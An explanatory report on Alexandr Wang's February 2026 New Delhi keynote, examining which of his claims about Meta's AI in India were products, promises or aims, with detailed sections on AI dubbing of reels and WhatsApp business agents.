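# Meta's AI models and use cases for India and the Global South, as presented by Alexandr Wang in February 2026

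## What Wang said in New Delhi and what kind of claim each statement was

On 19 February 2026 Alexandr Wang, Chief AI Officer of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave a keynote speech at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He described how people in India already use Meta's AI, from translating short videos to marking tumours on medical scans, and announced new AI models for later in the year. He also said he wanted the technology to serve needs particular to India and the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. The speech lasted less than ten minutes and covered both products already on people's phones and hopes for which he gave no date. Some news reports did not distinguish between the two.

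### The summit and the speaker

The summit ran from 16 to 20 February. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it was the fourth in a series of global meetings on AI, after Bletchley Park in Britain, Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South. The Tribune's *India a very positive case study* (2026) reported that more than 110 countries took part, with around 20 heads of state or government. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the series as shifting its focus from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI.

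The contentious issue that week was who would share in those benefits. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Nolan noted that the summit's closing declaration, a non-binding text adopted by 88 countries and international organisations, did not mention this. AI companies also endorsed voluntary commitments, including one directly relevant to Wang's theme, to strengthen the testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South.

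Wang founded Scale AI in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Meta's biography of him, *Alexandr Wang*. Scale labels data and supplies it to AI developers. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* that Meta paid that sum for 49% of Scale and hired Wang in June 2025. At the end of that month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gathered the company's AI businesses and projects into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Fortune (2025). Wang leads the organisation.

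### Models, fine-tuning and open weights

Much of what Wang said depends on the meaning of the word "model". A model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically. It gives the model an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over a huge number of examples.

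Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specialised dataset. A model that has learned to recognise edges, shapes and textures from everyday photographs does not have to learn them again from hospital scans. A university group can therefore adapt it with far less data and computing power than the original developer used.

Whether the group may do so depends on what the developer has released. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, most of which are called weights, and anyone can download, run and adapt the model under a licence. Companies often call such models open source, although they may not release the training data. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's products or a paid interface. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through that interface,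 but they set the terms and can change or withdraw the service. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps both its copy of the model and its patients' scans. At the same summit, Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI company Mistral, argued that every organisation that relies on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", Nolan reported.

### The speech in order

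Two transcripts of the speech exist, and each can be used to fix a fault in the other. dig.watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026) is complete, but it is a machine transcription of a recording and contains mistakes. It prints AIKosh, the Indian government's platform for sharing datasets and models, as "AI Coach", and it scrambles a sentence about tumours and leaves. The Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang's Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026) has a clear version of that sentence but breaks off before Wang reached government policy.

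Wang began by saying that his childhood in Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory town where his parents worked as physicists, led him to believe that science should serve society. He then gave the size of Meta's audience and described how people use its products. He said creators across India use Meta's AI to translate reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, into the viewer's language. Small businesses use agents on WhatsApp to answer customers' questions with information the business supplies. By his account, owners create these agents on their phones in ten minutes and use other Meta tools to make advertisements.

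He then praised Indian developers. iSTEM has built voice-first tools that help people with disabilities study, explore careers and complete digital tasks. SAM 3, a Meta segmentation model, marks which pixels of an image belong to an object. Researchers at Ashoka University used it to make OncoSeg, which outlines tumours and nearby organs at risk. AgriPoint has applied the same technology to leaves so that farmers can judge the health of their crops.

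Wang then turned to language. He said Meta had recently released its Omnilingual models, which recognise speech in more than 1,600 languages. He forecast live voice-to-voice translation for every spoken language within a few years, then said Meta was providing datasets in ten major Indian languages through AIKosh.

Wang turned to the new models only after this. He said the first would arrive "in the next couple of months" and that Meta would integrate them deeply with its products. The models were part of the company's larger goal of "personal superintelligence", an AI that knows a person's goals and interests and helps pursue them. It might track someone's diet and sleep, or contact venues for a party. Wang spent the rest of the speech on why Meta's commercial incentives should keep it responsible and on what governments should do. Near the end, he appealed for AI that fits local needs.

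His statements about technology fall into five kinds, and each kind calls for different evidence.

| What Wang described | Kind of claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation of reels | Meta product in use | Languages on offer and quality of the result |
| WhatsApp business agents | Meta product in use | Availability in India and number of active businesses |
| AI tools for advertisements | Meta product in use | Costs and sales with and without the tools |
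| iSTEM's tools for people with disabilities | Outside work; Wang named no Meta model | The model behind the tools and the experience of users |
| OncoSeg for tumours and organs at risk | Outside work built on a Meta model | Accuracy on patients' scans and use in hospitals |
| AgriPoint's leaf images | Outside work built on a Meta model | Accuracy in the field and use by farmers |
| Omnilingual speech recognition | Model already released | Error rates, language by language |
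| Datasets in ten Indian languages | Dataset already released | The files on AIKosh and their licence |
| Live translation of every spoken language | Long-term aim | None yet; "a few years" is the only date |
| New models, the first within a couple of months | Promise | Release dates |
| Models that push the frontier later in 2026 | Promise, softened by "I think" | Comparison with rival models |
| Personal superintelligence | Long-term aim | None that would settle it |
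| AI designed for India and the Global South | Long-term aim | None fixed; Wang named no product or date |

Some of these classifications are less certain than their one-line labels suggest. Wang presented iSTEM as an example of what Indian developers build, and his remarks link it to Meta only because he mentioned it soon after saying that people were using "our AI to do amazing things". He said that OncoSeg "can help" radiologists do in seconds what takes hours by hand, which is a claim about capability, and he did not say that any hospital had adopted it. The datasets are also a borderline case, because "we're providing" could refer to files already on the platform or files still to come.

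Wang linked the two halves of his speech. He said technology executives make "grand but vague assertions", whereas people were already using Meta's AI, and their use gave the company confidence in what it was building. This link is weaker than it sounds. The Ashoka researchers could adapt SAM 3 because Meta had let outsiders download it. Wang said only that the coming models would be part of Meta's products, and he left open whether anyone else could download them. The first, Muse Spark, was closed. Open-weight models followed later in the year, including Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, which Zuckerberg listed in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

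### More than half a billion Indians

Wang told the summit that Meta's apps reach three and a half billion people a day, more than half a billion of them in India. The India figure includes everyone who opens any of Meta's apps on a given day, even someone who sends a WhatsApp message but has never asked an AI a question. It is easy to mistake for a count of AI users, particularly in summaries that place it beside the list of AI applications. Business Today's *Meta's AI Chief Unveils Vision For Personal Superintelligence And India-Focused Innovation* (2026), for instance, gives "over 500 million users across Meta platforms" and goes straight on to translation, business tools and healthcare.

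The worldwide half of the statement agrees with Meta's accounts. Meta (2026) reported a daily average of 3.58 billion people across its apps for December 2025, and the figure had reached 3.64 billion by October 2026. Half a billion would be about 14% of the December total. The December results contain no figure for India, so that half of the statement depends on what Wang said. Storyboard18 (2026) reported in January that Meta had more than a billion monthly users in India across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Both India figures can be right, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only occasionally, and a total for three apps may count the same person three times.

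Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the company's earnings call for the second quarter of 2024 that India had become the largest market for Meta AI, the general assistant built into WhatsApp and Meta's other apps, NewsDrum reported. She did not say how many users India had, and that number can't be inferred from the ranking alone. OpenAI (2026) announced the day before Wang's speech that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India. Meta did publish a count for one of its AI products in October 2026, when it said that over 10 million people had set up its personal agent, Muse, but all of them were in the United States and Canada.

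Even a published count of Indian users would depend on how "user" is defined. Someone who watches a reel in Hindi that its creator recorded in English has used Meta's AI without asking for it, and perhaps without noticing. The count could be very large if it includes such viewers, but only a small part of the half billion if it is limited to people who type or speak to an assistant. Wang's figure is best read as the number of people to whom Meta could show an AI feature on an ordinary day. That reach is an advantage for a company distributing a product, but it isn't evidence that people want the feature or benefit from it.

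### "Your needs, not ours"

Wang did not mention Silicon Valley, although some summaries present his speech as a contrast between local needs and Silicon Valley's priorities. On dig.watch, the name appears only below the transcript, in machine-written commentary on how his remarks depart from "the typical Silicon Valley approach of universal solutions".

The contrast comes from two passages near the end of the speech. In the first, Wang listed four things that AI requires (talent, energy, data and computing power) and said that governments and industry should secure access to them in a way that "means you can build for your needs, not ours". His listeners would do the building, and Meta, like governments, would help them obtain the four things. A few sentences later he said, "I don't want these amazing technologies to be one-size-fits-all", and added that he wanted them to suit the challenges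 and opportunities of India, of societies across the Global South, and of the rest of the world. He did not say who would design them, and "these amazing technologies" refers to AI as a whole rather than to Meta's next models in particular.

In the full transcript, several hundred words separate Wang's announcement of new models from his wish for local fit, and nothing in between connects them. Two news reports linked the statements. The Morung Express' *New AI models tailored to address local needs in India, Global South* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, begins by stating that Meta will release new models this year and that they will serve local needs. The Mainstream's *Meta highlights India as key market to accelerate personal superintelligence vision* (2026) goes further and states that Meta plans models "designed specifically for different markets". Business Today (2026),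 reporting on the day of the speech, kept to the order of Wang's remarks and did not link them.

The difference matters for judging what Meta did next. In the news agency's version, Wang committed the company to models made for India and similar countries, so a single general model for all markets would break that commitment. In the transcript's version, he committed only to releasing something within a couple of months, which Meta did when Muse Spark came out on 8 April, seven weeks later. It is still fair to judge Meta by Wang's wish for locally designed AI, because he chose to voice it in front of governments, but he did not attach a model, language or date to it.

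Wang used the phrase "Global South" once, but every use case he presented came from India. He named no developer, business or user in Africa, Latin America or elsewhere in Asia. The Omnilingual models were the closest he came to a wider example, since their 1,600 languages extend far beyond India, but he mentioned them as a release and not as something people in those regions were using. Few other countries could offer Meta an audience of half a billion people or a government platform ready to host its datasets, so success in India would be weak evidence of how its models would do in Malawi or Bolivia.

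### Wang's other remarks at the summit

The Mainstream quotes Wang as saying that India "is one of the most important countries for Meta, full stop", and one of the few where the company could spread personal superintelligence very fast. This remark is not in the keynote, and neither transcript contains it. The article places it at the summit without naming a session, then quotes the keynote as if all the quotations came from one speech.

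A likely source is Wang's conversation the previous day, 18 February, with Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, at "Governing in the Age of AI", an event on the sidelines of the summit. The Tribune reports that Wang called India "a very positive case study" there, largely because of its talent, and said it had more consumer AI start-ups than the United States. Business Today's *Enormous optimism in India vs anxiety in Western countries* (2026) confirms the date and the two speakers. The Mainstream's quotation also compares Indian and American consumer AI companies, which suggests that it came from the same conversation. But the wording differs, and Wang may have made the comparison more than once that week, so the session remains unconfirmed.

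The Tribune reports Wang as saying he had heard the comparison the night before, at a dinner with Indian founders and venture capitalists. The Mainstream presents the statistic as fact.

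## Automatic dubbing of reels into Indian languages

Wang's first example was reels that play in the viewer's own language. Meta already offered this feature, though it had added most of the Indian languages only five weeks before he spoke. The feature uses dubbing, which here means replacing the speech in a reel with a spoken translation. For example, when a cook in Lucknow uploads a reel in Hindi, Meta's software makes a second soundtrack in Tamil, which plays for a viewer in Chennai whose preferred language is Tamil. If the cook chooses, the software also alters her lip movements to match the new words.

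Subtitles put the translation on the screen and leave the soundtrack unchanged, so they help only people who can read them quickly. *Edits app gets auto-translated bilingual captions* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta has added them to its video-editing app. Text translation, such as translating a comment under a post, involves no speech. A live interpreter, human or machine, translates speech but must start before the speaker has finished. Meta's *Speaking Our Languages* describes the difficulty of fitting a live translation model onto glasses that may have no internet connection.

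A dubbing system has the whole recording before it begins, runs in a data centre and can take minutes to finish. Well-dubbed reels would therefore be only partial evidence for Wang's forecast of real-time translation for every spoken language, which concerns live interpretation.

### How the software makes a dub

*Large-scale multilingual audio visual dubbing* (2020) describes the classic sequence. The system transcribes the speech, translates the text, and reads the translation aloud in a synthetic voice trained on the original speaker. It then adjusts the speed of the audio and video until their lengths match, and generates new images of the mouth. Errors at one stage carry into the next, so if the system transcribes a word incorrectly, it translates the wrong word.

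Most of what is public about Meta's own system comes from talks by its engineers. ikyle.me's *Instagram Video Translation System Overview Talk by Meta* summarises one that Jordi Cenzano gave in March 2025, and ZenML's *Building a Production AI Translation and Lip-Sync System at Scale* summarises an earlier one, from soon after Meta announced the feature in 2024. Both describe more than ten models working in sequence:

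1. One model separates the speaker's voice from background sound, and another identifies the language. If the system does not support that language, the process stops.
2. The software cuts the speech into short pieces at the ends of sentences and at natural pauses, because the translation model works best on clips of 10 to 15 seconds.
3. Seamless, Meta's speech translation model, turns each piece into speech in the new language.
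4. The software speeds up or slows down the result to fit the picture. The engineers' example was "I am going to the store", six words that become four in Spanish.
5. It puts the background sound back and joins the new soundtrack to the video.
6. If the creator has asked for lip-syncing, a further model generates frames in which the mouth follows the translated speech.

Seamless takes in speech and produces speech, whereas the 2020 system passes written text from stage to stage. A transcript loses a speaker's pace, pauses and excitement, but a speech-to-speech model can preserve some of them. When Meta published the Seamless family in December 2023, Willison noted in *Seamless Communication* that its SeamlessExpressive model was built to preserve speech rate and pauses. The main model accepted speech in 101 languages and could speak 35.

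How far this describes the Indian-language dubs can only be inferred. At the time of the earlier talk, the reels system supported six languages, but not Hindi, which Meta added about a year later. The published Seamless model produces speech in Hindi, Bengali and Telugu, but only text in Tamil, Marathi and Kannada. Meta's product dubs reels into all six of these Indian languages, so it must use something beyond the published model, perhaps a newer version or a separate speech synthesiser. In its announcements, Meta does not identify it and confirms only that the tool imitates the sound and tone of the creator's voice and can match the lip movements to the dubbed speech.

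### Redrawing the lips

*Neural Dubber* (2021) notes that when a video is dubbed into another language, the speaker's lip movements don't match the new words. Film studios choose translations that roughly fit the actor's lips, which sometimes makes them less accurate. *Improving Lip-synchrony in Direct Audio-Visual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2024) automates a similar idea by training a model to generate translated speech that fits the existing lip movements, leaving the face untouched. Meta instead alters the lip movements in the video to match the translated speech.

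To train a model to do this, the 2020 system's developers hid the mouth in each frame and had the model reconstruct it, using the matching audio and a few other frames of the same person. This training always uses the original speech. Once someone replaces the speech, no footage exists of the person saying the new words, and the original mouth movements no longer fit. *VidDub* (2026) also trains on replaced speech. For those examples, it scores the mouth only on how well it fits the sound, without penalising differences from the original mouth. This raised an automatic score of lip and sound agreement by 0.833 for replaced speech.

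Newer systems also tend to show the model the entire face and scene instead of a masked area. According to *TBDub* (2026), this helps with awkward poses and with hands or objects in front of the face, but it also lets the model change things that should stay the same. Neither work covers Meta's lip-syncing model, which ZenML describes as a general model that Meta tunes for each user and language.

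Meta's advice to creators reflects the same difficulties. In its launch post, Meta (2025) told them to face the camera, speak clearly, keep their mouths uncovered and avoid loud music. On Facebook, the tool handled up to two speakers if they did not talk over each other. A Meta session abstract on the website of the conference organiser Momento lists echo, background noise, several speakers, half-hidden faces and extreme angles as hard cases. A street interview at an Indian wedding has nearly all of these problems, so it is much harder to dub than a cookery lesson filmed on a tripod.

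### Which languages arrived, and when

Meta (2025) kept a running record of additions on its October announcement. Together with the launch post it gives this order:

| Date | Languages added | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | English and Spanish | Facebook and Instagram |
| 9 October 2025 | Hindi and Portuguese | Facebook and Instagram |
| 16 January 2026 | Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Kannada | Facebook and Instagram |
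| 4 June 2026, as "soon" | Arabic, Indonesian, French, Thai and Vietnamese | Facebook |
| 14 July 2026 | French, German, Italian, Japanese and Korean | Instagram |

Meta promised the five languages at an event for creators in Mumbai, two months before adding them in January, according to its *Instagram Empowers Creators to Go Global with Local Voice Translations and Fonts* (2025). None of the ten languages added in June and July was Indian, but those added in June extended the feature to other parts of the Global South, namely Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand and the Arabic-speaking countries.

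Social Media Today's *Instagram Reels adds more AI translations* reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, counted 14 languages that summer, while a Meta press release gave the total as 18. Both totals are correct. Each app had 14 languages, made up of the nine earlier ones and five new ones. The two apps together had 18 because French was among the new languages on both.

The tool is free and, in countries where Meta AI is available, open to all public Instagram accounts and to Facebook creators with at least 1,000 followers. A reel plays in the viewer's language only if its creator has turned the tool on and Meta supports that language, so Wang's phrase about translating reels "into the language of the person watching" is too broad.

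### How many Indians the languages covered

India's 2011 census, the latest with language figures, recorded the mother tongues of 1,210.9 million people. The table lists the eleven largest languages and English.

| Mother tongue | Speakers (millions) | Share of population | Dubbing on 19 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528.3 | 43.6% | Yes |
| Bengali | 97.2 | 8.0% | Yes |
| Marathi | 83.0 | 6.9% | Yes |
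| Telugu | 81.1 | 6.7% | Yes |
| Tamil | 69.0 | 5.7% | Yes |
| Gujarati | 55.5 | 4.6% | No |
| Urdu | 50.8 | 4.2% | No |
| Kannada | 43.7 | 3.6% | Yes |
| Odia | 37.5 | 3.1% | No |
| Malayalam | 34.8 | 2.9% | No |
| Punjabi | 33.1 | 2.7% | No |
| English | 0.3 | under 0.1% | Yes |

The supported languages have about 902.7 million speakers, or just under 75% of the population. The share was 44% before five of them were added on 16 January. The five largest unsupported languages, which include Gujarati and Punjabi, account for another 17.5%. Assamese, Maithili and many smaller languages make up the rest.

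The 75% coverage figure depends on what counts as Hindi. The census groups more than fifty mother tongues under that name, including Bhojpuri, with 50.6 million speakers, and Rajasthani, with 25.8 million. Only 322.2 million people named Hindi itself as their mother tongue, and if only they count as Hindi speakers, coverage falls to about 58%. Many Bhojpuri speakers understand standard Hindi well, but linguists commonly treat Bhojpuri as a separate language, so a Hindi dub is not in the language they speak at home.

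Adding Urdu speakers raises coverage to 79%. Hindi and Urdu differ greatly in script and formal vocabulary but much less in everyday speech, and the difference in script doesn't affect a dub. Many people whose mother tongue is Gujarati or Punjabi also understand Hindi, and far more Indians know English than grew up speaking it. So the share who could follow a dub in some supported language was probably well above 75%, while the share who could hear one in their own language was between 58% and 75%. The share who could hear their own language is the better test of Wang's claim, because he spoke of the viewer's language, not just one the viewer understands.

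### Viewers and time spent

Meta has given usage figures for the whole world but not for India. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 28 January, Susan Li said that hundreds of millions of people were watching AI-translated videos every day. She also said that dubbing was "driving incremental time spent on Instagram", meaning time people would not otherwise have spent there, but did not say how much time this was or how Meta measured it. Three months later, in Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), she put the audience at over half a billion people a week on each of Facebook and Instagram.

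These numbers do not show how fast the audience grew, because the first is daily and the second weekly. Adding the two apps together would count many people twice. The January figure is also a poor measure of dubbing into Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Kannada, which had been available for only twelve days. Half a billion weekly viewers is about a quarter of the almost two billion people who used Instagram daily at the time. Meta did not say how long someone must watch to be counted.

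India probably accounts for a good part of the total. In January, Social Media Today described it as the largest market for both apps, and six of the nine languages then available were Indian. The same report included Mosseri's statement that translated reels were reaching more people. Geekflare's *Instagram Reels Gets AI Voice Translation* reported a gain of about 20% in viewers in internal testing.

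Even mediocre dubs would be expected to increase a reel's reach. Once a Hindi reel has a Tamil soundtrack, Instagram can recommend it to Tamil speakers who wouldn't have seen it otherwise, and some of them will watch. Li acknowledged in April that this benefits Meta by giving it a more varied stock of videos to recommend. A better measure of quality than reach would be whether Tamil viewers watch the dubbed reel for as long as a comparable one made in Tamil. Dubbing could also help or hurt local creators. A Kannada comedian gains a possible audience in Delhi, but now competes at home with everyone whose reels Meta can dub into Kannada.

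### How good the dubs are

Meta's announcements of the six Indian languages contain no accuracy figures, and no independent test of these dubs appears to have been published. The closest figure comes from the 2024 trial, which did not include Hindi. The system successfully processed 90% of submitted videos, but that rate only measures how many videos got through the pipeline, so a fluent dub with the wrong meaning would count as a success.

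Quality is also hard to measure, and Meta's engineers called this an open research problem, according to ZenML. They wanted to assess whether the translation was correct, how well the new speech followed the speaker's rhythm, how closely the voice resembled the speaker's, and how well the lips matched the sound. Automatic scores agreed poorly with what people perceived, so the team relied on human raters and used statistics to correct for differences between raters.

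A convincing test for India would use ordinary reels and have people fluent in both languages judge the dubs without knowing which system made them. It would report results separately for each language pair, because good results for English into Hindi would not show how well the tool dubs Kannada into Marathi. The test would also need to include the features of everyday Indian speech that this kind of pipeline seems likely to handle badly.

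Code-mixing, or switching between languages within a conversation or sentence, makes dubbing harder. A beauty creator in Mumbai may speak Hindi but use English for every product and half the verbs. Meta's pipeline first identifies the language of the audio, but a reel like hers doesn't have just one. Even if the software handles this, it must either keep the English words in the Tamil dub, as many Tamil speakers would, or translate them into formal Tamil that people don't use when talking about makeup.

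A dubbing system can mistranslate names without any sign of an error. Asha is a common woman's name and also the Hindi word for hope, so a system that doesn't recognize the name may translate it as "hope". It may also translate idioms literally, such as the Hindi expression that a family's nose has been cut, which means the family has been disgraced. Accent matters at the first step, when software trained mostly on standard Hindi has to process the speech of someone from rural Bihar. Splitting the speech into clips of 10 to 15 seconds may make names and idioms harder to translate, since the sentence that clarifies their meaning can fall in another clip.

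These problems are predictions from the design, and Meta may have solved some of them. But its documented safeguard would not catch them, because it checks whether the translation is more toxic than the original. That check can detect an insult the speaker never said, but not an inoffensive mistranslation such as "Hope has come home".

### Borrowed voices and altered lips

A mistranslation in a dub is less obviously the translator's than one in a subtitle, because viewers hear it in the creator's own voice and see the creator's lips appear to form the words. The more convincing the dub, the more viewers will take its errors for the creator's opinions. This is serious for creators who give medical advice or comment on religion.

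Meta mainly responds by leaving the decision to creators, who turn translation on, choose whether to add lip-syncing, and can remove a dub later without affecting the original reel. 9to5Mac's *Facebook and Instagram now offer AI powered dubbing for video creators* (2025) adds that they can report errors. On Facebook they can also ask to approve each dub before it appears, but a creator who speaks only Hindi cannot tell whether the Kannada version is correct, and one who speaks Kannada has less need of the tool. Owners of Facebook Pages can also upload up to 20 dubbed soundtracks of their own for one reel, which gives those who can pay for a human translator another option.

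Consent is less clear for anyone else in the video. Meta's launch post describes controls for the person who posts the reel but none for a second speaker, whose voice and face the tool can also imitate. Some legal systems treat voices and faces as biometric data. Geekflare reported that rules on AI and biometrics initially kept creators in the European Union, Britain, Texas, Illinois and several other places from using the feature, although Meta's launch post does not list these restrictions. Geekflare did not name India among those places.

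Meta labels every dubbed reel "Translated with Meta AI", but the label is easy to overlook. Viewers can hear the original by choosing "Don't translate" in the audio and language settings. When German dubs spread in the summer of 2026, two German-language outlets ran explainers for puzzled readers. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehr Reels auf Deutsch* (2026) told them to look for the label under the profile name. News.at's *Mehr Reels auf Deutsch* (2026) found the altered lips astonishingly realistic in some cases but said they could also seem unsettling. Turning off lip-syncing avoids the altered lips, but the speaker's mouth then visibly doesn't match the dubbed audio.

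An app's label is lost when someone saves a video and forwards it. To address this, Meta's engineers described two further measures, an invisible watermark and metadata that records how AI has changed the video. The metadata is the weaker measure because a screen recording does not copy it.

Copying within Instagram is a separate risk. Technopolis News' *Instagram extends its anti-repost tool to AI-altered videos* (2026) reported on 17 November that Meta would start detecting AI-generated videos that combine a creator's original audio with new images, initially for a small group of creators. These creators can block a copy, have it credited to them, track it or leave it up. The tool looks for the original recording, so it might not catch someone who cloned a creator's voice to say something new.

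## AI agents that answer customers on WhatsApp

Wang described small businesses as already using an AI to answer their customers on WhatsApp, but WhatsApp did not announce the product for India until 7 May 2026, eleven weeks after the speech. Worldwide use grew quickly while the product was free. In August Meta began charging companies for it, at a single global price that many small Indian shops would find hard to justify.

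### What a business agent is

A business agent is an AI that answers a company's customers in a messaging app, using information the company supplies. Suppose a customer messages a sari shop in Jaipur asking for a green cotton sari under ₹2,000. The agent searches the shop's catalogue, suggests two saris with their prices, and offers to set one aside.

An older, scripted chatbot could do little with that message. It follows a menu that someone wrote in advance, such as "press 1 for opening hours", and fails when a customer asks something the writer didn't foresee. A business agent uses a language model to write a new reply each time, so it can make up a price, which a scripted chatbot can't do.

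Meta's general assistant (Meta AI) and personal agent (Muse) assist the person typing and do not reply on behalf of the shop.

Other companies sell agents that do the same job as Meta's. These agents run on the WhatsApp Business Platform, which lets a company's software send and receive messages. In a September pricing notice, Meta (2026) put these agents' replies in the same billing category as replies typed by staff, and gave its own agent a separate category.

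The Platform is different from the WhatsApp Business app, which small firms use on a phone. An owner who makes an agent on a phone in ten minutes, as Wang described, would be using the app. Many of Meta's published prices apply only to the Platform.

### Set-up and operation

Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026) announced the agent's worldwide release in June and said that a business could have one running "within minutes". It listed the agent's tasks as answering questions, recommending products from the catalogue, booking appointments, closing sales and qualifying leads (finding out whether someone is likely to buy before staff spend time on them).

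A ten-minute setup is believable for a shop that already has its catalogue and standard answers on WhatsApp, but a shop with 300 saris and none of them online would first have to photograph, describe and price them.

Once the agent is on, an exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The customer sends a message. This opens a 24-hour period in which the business may reply freely, and each new message from the customer restarts the clock. Outside that period a business can send only pre-written templates, so the agent can respond to customers but cannot approach them.
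2. The software gives the model the customer's message, together with the shop's information, its instructions and the conversation so far.
3. The model writes a reply. Larger companies can connect the agent to other systems, such as the online-shop software Shopify, so that it can also act for the business.
4. If the conversation reaches a point that the owner has reserved for people, the agent hands it over. In Meta's example, a customer is ready to pay but has an expired card, and a member of staff takes over.

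The owner can also step in at any time or switch the agent off. On the Platform, a company can limit the agent to a list of test customers before opening it to everyone.

Meta also wants the agent to help business owners directly. It has begun offering some businesses a morning briefing on the chats they missed overnight, and it plans to add market research and "competitive intelligence".

### Availability in India in February

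Three weeks before Wang spoke, Susan Li told investors that Meta's business agents, then called Business AIs, were doing well in Mexico and the Philippines. She did not mention India. Meta said people in those two countries and elsewhere were having more than one million conversations a week with the agents, and that it would bring them to more markets during the year.

Business AI launched in India in May. IBTimes India's *WhatsApp announces AI upgrade for round-the-clock SME customer support in India* (2026) reported that it would reach all eligible businesses on the WhatsApp Business app "over the coming weeks". It would handle conversations in Indian languages, and customers would soon be able to pay in the chat through UPI, India's instant payment system. In July, India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026) reported a second launch under the new name, along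 with features that help people find businesses in WhatsApp.

So Indian shopkeepers did not have general access to Meta's agent on 19 February. Wang's statement could still have been true in two ways. Some Indian businesses may have had early access to the agent in a trial, or he may have meant agents from other companies, which Indian businesses could already run on the Platform. The second reading fits his description poorly, since he was talking about owners with phones, and connecting outside software to the Platform usually takes a developer or a specialist firm.

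If it was a trial, Wang was right that the technology existed but misleading about how many people had it. By February, most of Meta's experience with business agents had come from outside India.

Wang could have named Mexico and the Philippines, which are both in the Global South. They would have been his only examples from outside India, and better ones for this product. People in both countries commonly use messaging apps to deal with shops, as people in India do, although Filipinos mostly use Messenger and Indians mostly use WhatsApp.

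### Growth since January

Meta has changed what it counts, which makes the growth hard to follow.

| Date | What Meta counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Active chats with business accounts each day, with or without AI | Over 1 billion |
| January 2026 | Conversations with business agents each week | Over 1 million |
| April 2026 | Conversations with business agents each week | Over 10 million |
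| June 2026 | Businesses using an agent on WhatsApp or Messenger | Over 1 million |
| July 2026 | Businesses using an agent each week | Over 1 million |

Meta said on an earnings call in October 2025 that agents were handling ten million conversations a week. That is about 1.4 million a day, compared with a billion active chats, or roughly one in 700. The two counts may define a conversation differently, but even after a large correction, agents would account for a very small share of businesses' conversations on Meta's apps.

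Only the tenfold rise between January and April compares the same measure at two dates. It happened while the agents were free and before the Indian launch, so it doesn't show whether Indian shops want an agent or whether anyone will pay for one. The two later figures count businesses. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that the million businesses were using agents every week "to talk to their customers or complete sales". That count would presumably include a shop whose agent answered only one question about opening hours that week.

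The July call came three days before Meta started charging on the Platform, so a later figure would be more informative. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) covers the October results and gives Zuckerberg's count of people with Muse accounts, but no new count of business agents. The table has no separate figures for India.

IBTimes India also cited a WhatsApp figure that 91% of online adults in India chat with a business every week, which helps explain why Meta wants to sell agents there. The figure measures willingness to message a business, and people may be willing because a person usually answers.

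### Results for businesses

Meta's most detailed example comes from Brazil, where Movida, a car-rental company with nearly 400 locations, had an agent handle the whole booking process on WhatsApp, from choosing a car to paying for it. Li told investors in July that returning customers could book in as few as three messages. Over one month, Movida reported 44% more daily bookings through WhatsApp than in the same period a year earlier, and said the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help.

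Both numbers come from Movida, and Meta chose which customer to present. The comparison with the previous year does not show how much of the increase the agent caused. Movida may have grown, or customers who used to book by phone or on the website may have switched to WhatsApp, which would raise bookings there without raising the company's total. The 85% figure could greatly overstate the agent's success if "resolved" includes customers who gave up.

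Car rental also suits an agent because the choices are few, the prices are in a database, and every booking follows the same steps. By contrast, a customer at a sari shop may send a photograph from a wedding, ask for something similar but less shiny, and then try to bargain. The owner may give a regular customer 10% off and a stranger no discount, and she has probably never written that rule down.

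Language adds to the difficulty. WhatsApp says the agent handles "all native languages in India", a very broad claim given that the 2011 census counted 121 languages with at least 10,000 speakers each. The claim is about coverage, so a shopkeeper can't tell from it how often the agent will misquote a price in Odia. Many Indians also type Hindi in Latin letters, with varied spellings and some English mixed in, so a model that does well on textbook Hindi could still misread their messages.

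A chain with shops in several states could measure much of this itself. It could switch the agent on for a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the two groups' total sales, including sales outside WhatsApp. Staff who speak each language could check a sample of replies for wrong prices and promises the chain never made. A small shop has too few customers for the sales comparison, but its owner can check the replies by reading the chats.

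Wang also mentioned AI tools for making advertisements, but Meta's Indian example is about placing them. Underneat, an online clothing brand, used to set up each campaign on Facebook and Instagram by hand. It switched to Meta's Advantage+ tools, which automate choices such as the audience, placement and budget. Li reported a 13% "incremental lift" in purchases and a 16% increase in the number of items shoppers put in their baskets. The word "incremental" suggests a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which would make this stronger evidence than Movida's, but Li did not describe the comparison or give the cost of the advertising. For its AI tools that make advertisements, Meta reported only that more than nine million small businesses worldwide had tried at least one.

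### What Meta charges

On the Platform, Meta began billing for replies from its own agent on 1 August 2026. On 1 October it resumed billing for replies from staff and from other companies' AI, which had been free since November 2024.

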